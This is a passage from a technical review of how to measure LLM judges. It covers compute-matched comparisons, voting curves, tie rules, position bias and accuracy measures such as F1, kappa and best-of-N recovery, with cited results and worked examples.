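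Splitting the answers also explains part of the gain. When Kim and colleagues split them in the same way for the 72-billion-parameter direct evaluator, its best-of-8 score rose from 48.2% to 49.9%. The 32-billion-parameter judge that reasoned about each step scored 50.3%.

### Thinking and voting measured in FLOPs

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, in *How Far Can SLMs Go Without 'Thinking' in the LLM-as-a-Judge Paradigm?*, used FLOPs to compare thinking with other ways of improving a small judge. The paper also circulates as *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*. They tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on RewardBench, showing every pair in both orders. The results for the largest model, averaged over the benchmark's four categories, were:

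| Method | Accuracy | FLOPs relative to the plain judge |
|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 79.1% | 1.00 |
| Three votes, no thinking | 80.0% | 3.00 |
| Seven examples in the prompt, no thinking | 83.6% | 8.16 |
| Thinking | 89.7% | 1.82 |

Thinking appears to add little compute here because reading the input accounts for about four fifths of the plain judge's FLOPs. Thinking used between 3.6 and 7.3 times as many output FLOPs as the plain judge, depending on the category. It therefore used fewer total FLOPs than three votes but more output FLOPs.

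Three votes come out at exactly 3.00 times the compute of one because the calculation counts the input three times. If the software processed the input once and reused the result, three votes would use only 1.3 to 1.5 times as much compute as one, which is less than thinking uses in every category. Caching could also remove most of the compute for the seven examples if they were the same in every prompt.

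These changes don't alter the main conclusion. Voting was a poor use of compute for this judge even with caching, since three votes added 0.9 points and thinking added 10.5. On safety questions, though, a rubric in the prompt did better than thinking, raising accuracy to 95.3% with 1.26 times the FLOPs, while thinking reached 87.7% with 1.50 times.

The absolute FLOP figures are less reliable than the ratios. The paper lists the same input FLOPs for all three model sizes, although the 4-billion-parameter model should need several times as many as the 0.6-billion-parameter one to read the same text. The calculation probably used one model's dimensions for all three. Its formula also counts a multiplication and the addition that follows as one operation, while the usual approximation of 2 × parameters × tokens counts them as two. This difference alone could cause a factor-of-two error when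 combining absolute figures from different papers.

### Matching by rollouts

A rollout is one complete output sampled from a model. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses rollouts to compare two kinds of judge, both trained on pairs of responses where humans preferred one. The paper's own judge is pointwise, which means it scores each response separately, here out of ten. The alternative is pairwise and compares two responses directly.

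They describe the comparison as having the same computation budget. With Qwen3-8B, the pairwise judge samples 4, 8 or 16 rollouts per pair, and IRPM samples half of that number for each of the two responses. The table shows average accuracy on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, two benchmarks for judges:

| Rollouts per pair | Pairwise judge | IRPM |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 73.5% | 71.6% |
| 8 | 74.9% | 74.0% |
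| 16 | 75.1% | 73.7% |

These are almost certainly training rollouts, because the IRPM scores are identical to those in the paper's test of different group sizes for training. The table therefore compares the two judges after similar numbers of training samples and doesn't show how accurate they are at equal inference compute. Even training compute is only approximately matched, since the judge reads two responses in a pairwise rollout and only one in an IRPM rollout.

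At inference, which trained judge needs more calls depends on the number of responses. IRPM needs two calls to decide a single pair, one per response, while a pairwise judge needs one, or two if it sees both orders. Averaging eight scores per response takes 16 calls per pair, and it brought the 32-billion-parameter version of IRPM to within 0.4 points of the best pairwise judge in the paper. IRPM needs fewer calls when there are eight responses to rank, because it can score each one once in eight calls, while a pairwise judge needs 28 calls to compare every pair once.

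Song and colleagues measured this second situation by using the judges to train another model. At each step, that model wrote eight responses per prompt. The pairwise judge from *Reward Reasoning Model* compared each response with four others, making 32 comparisons, slightly more than a full round robin. IRPM made eight calls, which Song and colleagues report as 25% of the computation. That figure is a ratio of calls. The ratio of tokens may be even lower, depending on how much the two judges write, because each pairwise call also reads an extra response.

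On the same hardware, judging took 210 seconds per training step with IRPM and 560 seconds with RM-R1, another pairwise judge. A conventional reward model that outputs only a number took 133 seconds. IRPM took 22 hours longer to train than RM-R1, but using it shortened the training of the model being judged by 61 hours, a net saving of 39 hours in a single run.

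## How is the curve for repeated verdicts measured?

A voting curve shows how often a judge is right as k changes, where k is the number of verdicts it gives on each case before a rule combines them into one. The experimenter can calculate every point from one set of stored verdicts instead of running the judge separately for each k. For example, nine verdicts per case are enough for every point up to k = 9, and collecting them takes no more calls than measuring the nine-vote point alone.

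### From a bank of verdicts to a curve

The experimenter runs the judge J times on each case with identical settings and stores every verdict. For a vote of size k, the software picks k of the J verdicts, combines them and compares the result with the benchmark's label. It repeats this for other subsets of size k, then averages the accuracy over the subsets and then over the cases.

For majority votes between two labels, a formula replaces the random picking. If c of the J verdicts on a case are right and k is odd, the share of subsets with a correct majority is

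Σ C(c, j) · C(J − c, k − j) / C(J, k), summed over all j greater than k/2,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose a judge is right in six of nine verdicts on one case. The case then contributes 66.7% to the one-vote point, 77.4% to the three-vote point, 88.1% to the five-vote point and 100% to the points at seven and nine. There is only one subset of size nine, so at that point every case counts as simply right or wrong.

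Each subset of k verdicts must be drawn without replacement. If the software can pick the same verdict twice, it counts the copy as a new vote, which makes the curve too flat. For a judge with a 0.7 chance of being right, the majority of three independent votes is correct 78.4% of the time. Drawing three votes with replacement from a bank of three lowers that to 71.9% on average.

*When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) proves that J verdicts per case give unbiased estimates of majority accuracy for every odd number of votes up to J. There is no such guarantee beyond J. For example, two judges can have the same distribution of the number of correct verdicts per case when each case has nine verdicts, yet differ in majority accuracy at 15 votes, however many cases the benchmark has. Extending the curve past J votes therefore requires an assumption about its shape.

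The method also assumes that the verdicts on a case are independent draws with the same chance of being right. Showing response A first in exactly half of the calls breaks this assumption if the order affects the judge. To avoid this, the experimenter can choose the order at random for each call, or make sure every subset contains equally many calls in each order.

### Two judges that are both 70% accurate

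If q is the judge's chance of being right on a case, the chance that a majority of k verdicts is right, for odd k, is

P(q) = Σ C(k, j) · qʲ · (1 − q)ᵏ⁻ʲ, again summed over all j greater than k/2.

The height of the voting curve at k is the average of P(q) over the cases. Suppose one invented judge, the steady judge, has a 0.7 chance of being right on each case. Another, the split judge, is always right on half of the cases and has a 0.4 chance of being right on each of the rest.

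| Votes | Steady judge | Split judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 65.9% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 63.3% |
| No limit | 100% | 50% |

Voting makes a judge return its more likely answer more often, whether that answer is right or wrong. The split judge leans towards the wrong answer on its difficult half, so five votes reduce its accuracy there from 40% to 31.7%. Single-verdict accuracy therefore doesn't determine the curve, or even whether it rises or falls.

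A curve can also turn around. In one of Liu's examples, the chance of being right is 0.8 on 60% of cases and 0.3 on the others. Accuracy is 60.0% with one vote, 62.4% with three and 63.0% with five, then slowly falls back towards 60%. Going from k = 2n + 1 votes to k + 2 changes the accuracy on a case by

C(2n + 1, n + 1) · [q(1 − q)]ⁿ⁺¹ · (2q − 1),

because two more votes can change the outcome only if one vote had decided it. The bracket shrinks fastest when q is far from one half. Cases at 0.8 therefore settle early, while cases at 0.3 keep getting worse for longer. An experimenter who stopped at five votes would have seen only the rise. Liu cites an experiment by Khan and colleagues (2024) in which the accuracy of GPT-4-Turbo as a judge declined slightly with more votes.

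Two verdicts per case reveal much more about voting accuracy than one. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) calculates the highest and lowest voting accuracy compatible with such pairs. A majority vote of three is certain to be more accurate than a single verdict if pairs with exactly one right verdict are more than twice as common as pairs with two wrong ones. The steady judge easily meets this condition, since 42% of its pairs have exactly one right verdict and 9% have two wrong ones. The split judge does not meet it, since its figures are 24% and 18%.

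For the split judge, the pairs show only that three-vote accuracy is between 67.6% and 77.9%, so voting could raise or lower accuracy. With unlimited votes, the range widens to 46% to 94%. Both ranges assume that the share of each kind of pair is known exactly. Estimating those shares from a small sample of cases would widen the ranges further.

In experiments with two-label language tasks, Liu also found that one model was less accurate than another on single calls but more accurate after voting. A ranking of judges by single verdicts may therefore be wrong for someone who plans to use five verdicts.

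Papers should report the number of right verdicts and the total number of verdicts for each case. From these counts, readers can recalculate the majority curve for every odd number of votes up to the size of the bank and see how many cases the judge usually gets wrong. If the judge gives scores, papers have to report those too, because readers can't calculate the results of other ways of combining scores from the counts alone.

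### What happens to a tie?

With an even number of votes, the result depends on the tie rule. If a coin flip settles ties between two labels, an even number of votes is exactly as accurate as the odd number before it. If ties count as errors, the curve zigzags:

| Votes | Steady judge, coin flip | Steady judge, tie = wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 70.0% | 49.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 78.4% |
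| 4 | 78.4% | 65.2% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 83.7% |

Comparing two votes with four would show a gain of 16 points under the second rule and 8.4 points under the first.

Sampling an odd number of verdicts doesn't always prevent ties, because an unreadable verdict may leave an even number of votes. *Judging in Latent Space* (Yuan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used two rules for ties. In the main benchmark runs, the earliest readable verdict settled a tie, which is as fair as a coin flip when the verdicts are independent draws. In the efficiency runs, a tie made the whole prediction invalid. The difference is small if nearly every verdict is readable, but that needs to be checked before results from the two sets of runs are plotted on one curve.

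### The combining rule is part of what is measured

Suppose a pointwise judge scores two responses three times each. Response A gets 7, 7 and 9, and response B gets 7, 7 and 4. Taking each response's most frequent score gives a tie at 7. Averaging the same scores, which takes no extra inference compute, puts A ahead by 7.7 to 6.0.

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared these rules without sampling any votes. They read the probabilities that a judge assigned to the possible verdicts, such as scores from 1 to 9, and used either the most likely verdict (the mode) or the probability-weighted average (the mean). As the number of sampled scores grows, their most frequent value approaches the mode and their average approaches the mean. For a judge that scores without reasoning first, the comparison therefore shows the accuracy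 that each voting rule would approach with more votes.

The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons across four judges, two benchmarks and several prompt formats. With pointwise scores and no written reasoning, GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench was 84.0% with the mode and 88.0% with the mean, and Llama-3.1-8B's was 72.2% and 79.3%.

Ties explain nearly all of the mean's advantage over the mode. The benchmark gives half credit for a tie, and the mode produced ties on 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama. The mean keeps slight preferences that are lost when only the most likely score is used, and it identified the better response in 72% and 69% of those tied pairs. Replacing half credit with these rates adds about 3.7 percentage points for GPT-4o and 6.7 for Llama, close to the observed gains of 4.0 and 7.1.

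Accuracy also depends on when the results from the two presentation orders are combined. Wang and colleagues showed Llama each pair of responses in both orders, with the first response, the second or a tie as possible verdicts. Accuracy on RewardBench was 56.7% when they took the most likely verdict in each order and then combined the two, and 73.1% when they averaged the probabilities across the orders before taking the most likely verdict. If the two verdicts contradict each other, the first method always gives a tie, while the second can still pick the response that Llama preferred more strongly.

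The study used older judges and didn't combine verdicts from many reasoning traces, so its numbers don't apply to current reasoning judges. But it shows why reading the probabilities after one trace is a poor substitute for more votes. Once GPT-4o had written its reasoning, the typical spread of its pointwise scores on RewardBench fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. The probability was by then mostly concentrated around one score, and a second trace might have led to a different one.

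Papers also use "voting" for quite different rules. DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter judge from Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek, scores responses from 1 to 10, and its "vote" is the sum of each response's scores across all runs. The software shuffles the responses before every run, so the sum combines scores given under different orders.

With 32 runs, adding all the scores gave 71.0 on the paper's main average. Adding only the scores from the 16 runs that a separate trained model rated most reliable gave 72.8, and using only the highest-rated run gave 71.5. Rating the runs takes extra compute, but most of the difference comes from how the procedure uses the existing verdicts.

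### How much did voting help in practice?

*Reward Reasoning Model* reports RewardBench accuracy for one verdict and for a vote of 16. Voting raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 82.2% to 84.8%, and the 32-billion-parameter judge's from 91.2% to 91.9%. If each judge had the same chance of being right on every case, voting would have raised both above 99%. Most of their errors must therefore come from cases where the judge is more often wrong than right, as the split judge is on its difficult half.

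The gains also varied by category. The smaller judge gained 4.4 points on ordinary chat comparisons and 3.8 on reasoning, but only 1.1 on difficult chat comparisons and 0.6 on safety. Each curve has only two points, so it doesn't show whether the gains came in the first three votes or continued up to 16.

The same paper shows that the size of the gain depends on how the verdicts are used. On pairs from three knowledge and maths datasets, five votes raised the larger judge's average accuracy from 80.7% to 81.7%. When that judge had to pick the best of 32 responses in a knockout tournament, five votes per comparison raised accuracy from 77.4% to 79.7%. A response must win five rounds to be picked, so one random error can eliminate a correct response. With five votes, the smaller judge's tournament accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 49.2% to 49.0%.

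Yuan and colleagues give three points for a direct judge, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to output only "Response A" or "Response B". The subsets come from RewardBench and its successor, RewardBench 2:

| Subset | One vote | Five votes | Nine votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.92% | 91.62% | 90.78% |
| Chat Hard | 67.21% | 67.43% | 67.56% |
| Precise IF | 35.94% | 41.56% | 41.25% |
| Focus | 85.15% | 86.57% | 86.47% |

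On Chat Hard, the curve is nearly flat. With five votes, the judge got only two more of its 912 judgments right than with one vote. On Precise IF, which tests whether responses follow exact instructions, accuracy rose by 5.6 points and then stopped rising.

If each case is a single choice between two labels, voting should make a judge that scores below 50% less accurate. But the Precise IF scores are consistent with 320 cases of three comparisons each, so a case probably counts as right only if the judge gets all three right. A judge that is right on 71% of comparisons, with independent errors, would then score 36%. Voting can help such a judge a lot because it removes random errors from all three comparisons.

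Yuan and colleagues attribute the flat Chat Hard curve to the direct judge's lack of reasoning. A judge that writes several different evaluations can notice different things in each. Repeated calls to a direct judge with the same prompt sample from the same two label probabilities, so the majority approaches whichever label was more likely from the start. Always taking the more likely label would give that verdict in one call. The rise on Precise IF may therefore come mostly from removing noise that the sampling added.

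Their comparison supports part of this explanation. With five votes, a judge that had the same base model and training data but wrote out its evaluation rose from 31.9% to 45.0% on Precise IF. It gained only 0.7 points on Chat Hard, however, so written reasoning doesn't guarantee a steep curve.

### Where does the curve start?

The apparent gain from voting also depends on how the single verdict used for comparison was produced. Voting needs verdicts sampled with some randomness, but many papers produce the single verdict with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. A greedy verdict and a single sampled verdict can differ in accuracy.

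Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained judges at Meta and tested them on PPE, a benchmark that contains both human preferences and pairs with one verifiably correct response. The table sets their results beside those of DeepSeek-GRM, whose scores are averages over four sets of cases and so are comparable only within their own row:

| Judge | One greedy verdict | One sampled verdict | 32 combined |
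|---|---|---|---|
| J1 pairwise, 8 billion parameters | 59.8 | – | 61.3 |
| J1 pairwise, 70 billion | 69.6 | – | 70.4 |
| J1 pointwise, 8 billion | 54.5 | 55.8 | 60.4 |
| J1 pointwise, 70 billion | 57.8 | 57.9 | 70.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27 billion | 69.9 | 67.9 | 71.0 |

DeepSeek-GRM scores 3.1 points higher with 32 votes than with one sampled verdict, but only 1.1 points higher than with one greedy verdict. About two thirds of the apparent gain therefore makes up for what was lost by sampling instead of decoding greedily. A voting curve should start from the sampled verdict, since every other point uses the same settings. But someone who now uses greedy verdicts and is deciding whether to pay for 32 votes needs the 1.1-point figure. Plotting the greedy result as a horizontal line lets readers see both gains, and Whitehouse and colleagues do this in their plots.

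The two papers also sampled at different temperatures, J1 at 1 and DeepSeek-GRM at 0.5. A higher temperature makes the votes more varied but can make each one less likely to be correct. This may change both the start and the slope of the curve, so a curve measured at one temperature may not hold at another.

The pairwise J1 judges gained little on average, but their gains varied. The smaller one rose from 70.0% to 76.6% on maths pairs but only from 60.3% to 60.6% on human preferences. The pointwise judges gained far more, up to 12.2 points for the larger model.

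Much of that gain probably comes from breaking ties. The larger pointwise judge gave both responses the same score on 13.7% of the pairs with a verifiably correct response, and the paper appears to count these ties as errors. Averaging 32 scores breaks most ties, and accuracy on all such pairs, tied or not, rose from 65.0% to 74.8%. If ties received half credit, the judge would have started at about 71.9%, and the gain would have been roughly 3 points instead of 9.8. The same calculation for the smaller judge reduces its gain from 6.9 points to about 2.2.

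## Which measure of accuracy should be plotted?

As the J1 judges' ties show, the same verdicts can produce a large gain or a small one, depending on the scoring rule. How to score verdicts is therefore part of the design of a scaling curve, and the best choice depends on what someone will use the judge for. Readers also need to know what a judge could score without reading the responses:

| Measure | Definition | Score without reading | Decision it helps with |
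|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict accuracy | Share of verdicts that match the label | Share of the most common label | Whether to trust single verdicts |
| F1 for errors | Balance of missed errors and false alarms | Up to 2π/(1 + π), if a share π of responses contain errors | Whether to use the judge to find faults |
| Pairwise accuracy, one order | Share of pairs in which the judge picks the better response | 50% in random order | Whether to use it to label preferences |
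| Position-consistent accuracy | Share of pairs judged correctly in both orders | 0% to 50% | Whether its preferences survive reordering |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond what chance would produce | 0 | How to compare results across label sets |
| Mean absolute error | Average distance from the reference score | Error of the best constant score | Whether to use its scores as they are |
| Best-of-N selection | Share of questions on which the judge picks a correct response | Average share of correct candidates | Whether to let it choose answers |
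| Rank correlation between systems | Similarity between the judge's ranking of systems and the human one | 0 | Whether to use it for a leaderboard |

Suppose three systems, X, Y and Z, each answer three questions. Humans score every answer from 1 to 5, and so does a judge, once with 1,000 thinking tokens and once with 8,000. The invented scores below are in the order X, Y, Z:

| Question | Humans | Judge, 1,000 tokens | Judge, 8,000 tokens |
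|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 3, 2 | 4, 1, 2 | 5, 3, 2 |
| 2 | 4, 5, 1 | 3, 4, 1 | 5, 4, 1 |
| 3 | 5, 4, 3 | 4, 2, 3 | 5, 4, 3 |

If a score of 4 or 5 is a pass, these scores give the following results:

| Measure | 1,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score matches | 33% | 78% |
| Mean absolute error | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Pass/fail accuracy | 78% | 100% |
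| F1 for failures | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 78% | 89% |
| Best-of-3 selection | 100% | 67% |
| Rank correlation between systems | 1 | 1 |

Most measures improve, but the judge gets worse at picking the best answer. At 1,000 tokens, it puts Y and Z in the wrong order on questions 1 and 3, which doesn't affect its top choice. At 8,000 tokens, its only ordering mistake is putting X above Y on question 2, where Y is the best answer. The ranking of the systems is already perfect at 1,000 tokens, so it can't improve.

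Accuracy measures can also diverge slightly on real data. When Grayzel raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning effort, its pass/fail agreement with humans didn't change, but F1 fell from 0.771 to 0.761 and rank correlation with the human grades fell from 0.714 to 0.704. On 200 proofs, these differences are too small to show that the judge got worse.

### Accuracy and F1 when errors are rare

Let TP be the number of errors the judge finds, FN the number it misses, and FP the number of good responses it wrongly flags. Then

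F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

A judge that flags every response has an F1 of 0.67 if half the responses contain errors, but only 0.15 if 8.3% do. F1 curves from benchmarks with different shares of errors are therefore hard to compare.

Accuracy has the opposite problem, since a judge that passes everything looks good when errors are rare. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, compare two judges on 1,000 responses, of which 83 contain a violation:

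| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations found, out of 83 | 63 | 47 |
| False alarms, out of 917 | 133 | 69 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 90% |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Balanced accuracy | 81% | 75% |

A judge that passed all 1,000 responses would be 91.7% accurate and beat both. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the share of violations found and the share of good responses passed, so its chance level is 50% no matter how rare violations are.

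Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy for choosing a judge that will compare how often models misbehave. If two models' true violation rates differ by Δx, the judge will measure a difference of J · Δx on average, where J = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1. Judge A would shrink a 10-point difference to 6.1 points, and judge B would shrink it to 4.9.

This argument makes judge A look better than it is, because its false alarms also add noise. Near this violation rate, the two judges would detect a difference between models about equally well. Judge B's 116 flags are also closer to the true number of violations than judge A's 196. For a scaling curve, it's probably best to plot the two shares separately, so readers can see whether a larger budget helps the judge recognise violations or just makes it stricter.

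### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

The chance term assumes that the judge and the humans assign labels at their usual rates but independently of one another. If both pass 90% of responses, they'll agree on 82% by chance, so an observed agreement of 91% gives a kappa of only 0.5.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that agreement of 80% to 85% on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chat responses, corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. The paper puts chance agreement at about one third, but the formula for kappa would then give 0.70 to 0.78. A kappa of 0.48 requires chance agreement of about two thirds, which would mean that one label was much more common than the others. A paper that reports kappa should therefore also report how often the judge and the humans used each label.

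For scores on a scale, quadratic-weighted kappa gives large disagreements more weight:

κ_w = 1 − Σ (i − j)² Oᵢⱼ / Σ (i − j)² Eᵢⱼ.

Oᵢⱼ is the number of cases that the judge scored i and the humans scored j, and Eᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance. Confusing a 1 with a 5 counts sixteen times as much as confusing a 4 with a 5.

Exact agreement and weighted kappa can rank the same datasets in opposite orders. In Rao and Callison-Burch's data, individual human raters matched the rounded average of the others on 64.9% of ratings of whole dialogues and 51.4% of ratings of learners' essays, but weighted kappa was 0.29 for the dialogues and 0.50 for the essays. On HelpSteer2, always giving the same score was right 60.0% of the time, even though a constant score has a kappa of 0. The three LLM judges in Rao and Callison-Burch's main runs were right between 39.2% and 54.6% of the time. If a judge's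 exact accuracy rises on such a set, it may just be using the most common score more often.

Collot and colleagues object that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the true labels are known, and that kappa can fall towards zero when one label is rare. For one judge on one benchmark, kappa usually adds little because it tends to rise and fall with accuracy. Kappa is more useful for comparing benchmarks with different numbers of labels.

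Mean absolute error is easier to interpret, but it combines consistent bias with errors that vary from case to case. A judge that scores every essay one level too low has an error of 1 and no exact matches, yet it ranks the essays perfectly. Adding one to every score would remove the error without using any inference compute. Rao and Callison-Burch found that the LLM judges gave lower average scores than the human raters on six of seven sets of graded cases. A curve of absolute error should therefore come with the average signed difference between the judge's scores and the humans', so that readers can see how much of the improvement a fixed correction would have achieved.

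### One order or both?

A pairwise judge that always picks the first response scores about 50% if the better response comes first in half of the pairs, and about 50% again if the experimenter swaps the responses in every pair. Its position-consistent accuracy is 0%, because it never judges a pair correctly in both orders. A judge that flips a coin on every call scores 50% in a single order and has a position-consistent accuracy of 25%. A judge that picks a response at random and keeps that choice after the swap scores 50% on both measures.

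When a verdict flips with the order, exactly one of the two verdicts is right, so, as *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) notes, the two accuracies on that pair sum to one. If s is the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders and f is the share that flip, then

average accuracy over the two orders = s + f/2.

Suppose more thinking reduces flips by 10 percentage points, and half of the pairs that stop flipping become consistently right and half consistently wrong. Position-consistent accuracy then rises by 5 points, and average accuracy doesn't change.

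Whitehouse and colleagues trained their smaller pairwise J1 judge with a reward for being right in both orders. On pairs with a verifiably correct response, its accuracy in one order fell from 59.2% to 58.4%, while its position-consistent accuracy rose from 39.1% to 43.9%. This compares two checkpoints rather than two inference budgets, but a larger budget could have a similar effect.

An accuracy curve can be misleading if the judge always sees the two responses in the same order. On JudgeBench, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 67.4% in one order and 42.3% in the other. If extra thinking removed this judge's position bias and did nothing else, its accuracy would fall in the first order and rise in the second.

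Papers also use the term "both orders" to mean different measures. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) averages the accuracy in the two orders. Whitehouse and colleagues count a JudgeBench pair as correct only if the judge is right in both orders, but they use a single random order on RewardBench. Their larger pairwise judge scored 60.0% on JudgeBench and 93.3% on RewardBench. Part of that gap comes from the measure, since the judge scored 68.9% and 72.6% on JudgeBench when each order was scored separately.

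More thinking doesn't reliably remove position bias. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) varied the order of the score options in a rubric and found that the bias of gpt-oss judges didn't steadily rise or fall with effort. Average accuracy is enough for someone who will show each pair once, in random order, but anyone who will run both orders and send disagreements to a person also needs the flip rate.

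### Which tie rule?

The tie rule can determine whether a curve rises, stays flat or falls. Take an invented judge that scores two responses separately and sometimes gives both the same score:

| | 1,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 55% | 66% |
| Tied | 30% | 8% |
| Wrong | 15% | 26% |
| Accuracy if ties are errors | 55% | 66% |
| Accuracy if ties earn half credit | 70% | 70% |
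| Accuracy if ties are left out | 78.6% | 71.7% |

The larger budget replaced 22 percentage points of ties with 11 points of right verdicts and 11 points of wrong ones, which is no better than a coin flip. Giving ties half credit correctly shows no gain in accuracy. Half credit is a good default when someone has to choose a response, because breaking ties at random gives the same accuracy on average. If a person reviews the ties instead, accuracy excluding ties and the tie rate are both useful.

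Half credit for a tie makes less sense when the humans had no preference either. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) treats ties as appropriate on such pairs, but as a loss of information on pairs where humans agree that one response is better. *Ties Matter* (2023), a study of measures for machine translation, gives credit for correctly predicting a tie and treats score differences below a threshold as ties. A scaling experiment should set this threshold by the same procedure at every budget, preferably on cases not used to measure accuracy.

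Ties can matter even more in best-of-N selection. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) had a judge choose among eight candidates in 40 cases. The judge achieved 14.2% of the possible improvement when ties went to the earliest candidate, 6.1% when they went to the latest, and 19.1% when they were broken at random. None of these results differed significantly from choosing without a judge.

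### Picking the best response

The chance level for selection depends on the candidates. If 40% of the responses to each question are correct, a random choice is right 40% of the time. A perfect judge still fails on questions with no correct candidate. A common solution is to report how much of the possible improvement the judge achieves:

recovery = (judge − random choice) / (perfect choice − random choice).

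Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a judge on 5,000 prompts with four responses each. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but selecting responses by those scores recovered only 21.0% of the possible improvement. Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts, which don't help with choosing among responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was 0.27, and the judge gave tied scores to 67% of pairs. In a separate test with two responses per prompt, having the judge compare them directly raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%.

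The voting gains in *Reward Reasoning Model* show how far pairwise accuracy and selection can diverge on the same dataset. The table breaks them down, from one verdict to five votes per comparison:

| Judge | Dataset | Pairwise | Best-of-32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | MMLU-Pro | 66.5 → 68.3 | 69.1 → 69.4 |
| 7 billion | MATH | 88.0 → 90.5 | 82.0 → 86.1 |
| 7 billion | GPQA | 57.9 → 58.3 | 49.2 → 49.0 |
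| 32 billion | MMLU-Pro | 80.5 → 81.3 | 81.3 → 83.0 |
| 32 billion | MATH | 94.3 → 95.4 | 89.8 → 91.8 |
| 32 billion | GPQA | 67.4 → 68.4 | 61.1 → 64.3 |

For the smaller judge on GPQA, voting raised pairwise accuracy and lowered selection accuracy, but both changes are too small to mean much. Frick, Li and colleagues built these datasets for *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), with up to 512 questions each and five pairs per question. With 512 questions, the 0.2-point fall in selection accuracy would be one question, and the 0.4-point rise in pairwise accuracy would be about ten pairs. Random pairing in the knockout tournament could easily cause a difference of one question.

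The contrast is clearer elsewhere in the table. Voting added 1.8 points to the smaller judge's pairwise accuracy on MMLU-Pro but only 0.3 to its selection accuracy. For the larger judge on GPQA, it added 1.0 point to pairwise accuracy and 3.2 to selection accuracy. The pairwise test draws a correct and an incorrect response at random, while the tournament depends on comparisons among the responses that keep winning. If the judge consistently prefers one wrong response, that response can win the tournament even if the judge gets most pairs right.

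### Small judges on RewardBench and JETTS

JETTS, the benchmark in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, tests how well ten judges of 7 to 70 billion parameters can guide another model in maths, code and instruction-following. In one task, the judge picks from ten responses by the same generator. In another, it compares unfinished responses and decides which ones the generator should continue. For both tasks, the paper reports normalised helpfulness:

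h = (p_judge − p_greedy) / (p_oracle − p_greedy).

Here, p_judge is the performance of the responses the judge picks, p_greedy is that of the generator's greedy response, and p_oracle is that of a perfect choice. A judge with h below 0 is worse than no judge, because the greedy response is available without one. Choosing randomly among the ten responses gives an h of −0.193.

On RewardBench, the 8-billion-parameter version of the judge Skywork-Critic is only about 4 points less accurate than the 70-billion-parameter version. On JETTS, the smaller version scores 0.039 at picking responses and the larger one 0.177, and for unfinished responses the scores are 0.046 and 0.132. Someone who had seen only the RewardBench results might reasonably have chosen the smaller judge to save compute, and would have lost most of the larger judge's benefit on JETTS.

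The benchmarks differ in their data as well as their measures. RewardBench pairs responses from different generators, so a judge can often use differences in style. JETTS takes all its candidates from one generator, which removes many of these clues. The comparison also varies model size rather than thinking length, so it doesn't show that longer thinking would help more on JETTS. It still shows that a nearly flat curve on RewardBench is weak evidence that a judge has stopped becoming more useful.

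JETTS also tests whether a judge's written criticism helps the generator revise its answer. No judge's criticism led to revised answers that beat both the greedy response and simple selection. Verdict accuracy doesn't measure the quality of criticism, so an experimenter who wants to know whether more thinking improves criticism has to measure the revised answers.

### Why a system ranking stops improving first

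To compare two systems, people usually average a judge's verdicts over many questions. Suppose system X gives the better answer on a share w of questions, and the judge is right with probability q on each question, whichever system is better. X's expected win rate according to the judge is

½ + (2q − 1)(w − ½).

Random mistakes shrink the measured difference between the systems but don't reverse it as long as q is above one half. If w is 0.6 and q is 0.66, the judge gives X an expected win rate of 53.2% and, over 1,000 questions, ranks X first about 98% of the time. Raising q to 0.80 is a large improvement in the verdicts, but it adds only about 2 percentage points to the chance of a correct ranking. With 100 questions, the same improvement would raise that chance from about 74% to 89%.

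Frick and colleagues' results for 20 systems show this saturation. An ensemble of judges agreed with more human preferences than Gemini 1.5 Pro did (68.6% versus 65.7%), but its ranking of the systems had a slightly lower Spearman correlation with the human ranking (0.965 versus 0.970).

A judge's most common mistakes also tend to have little effect on its ranking. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026), judges compared pairs of school texts in both orders. On one set of 200 texts, Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict in both orders for only 22% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, yet their rankings correlated almost equally well with the human ranking (0.676 and 0.691). Most verdicts that change with the order involve texts of similar quality, so they change the ranking little. Across judges and datasets, consistency on pairs that humans rated far apart tracked ranking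 quality much better than overall consistency did.

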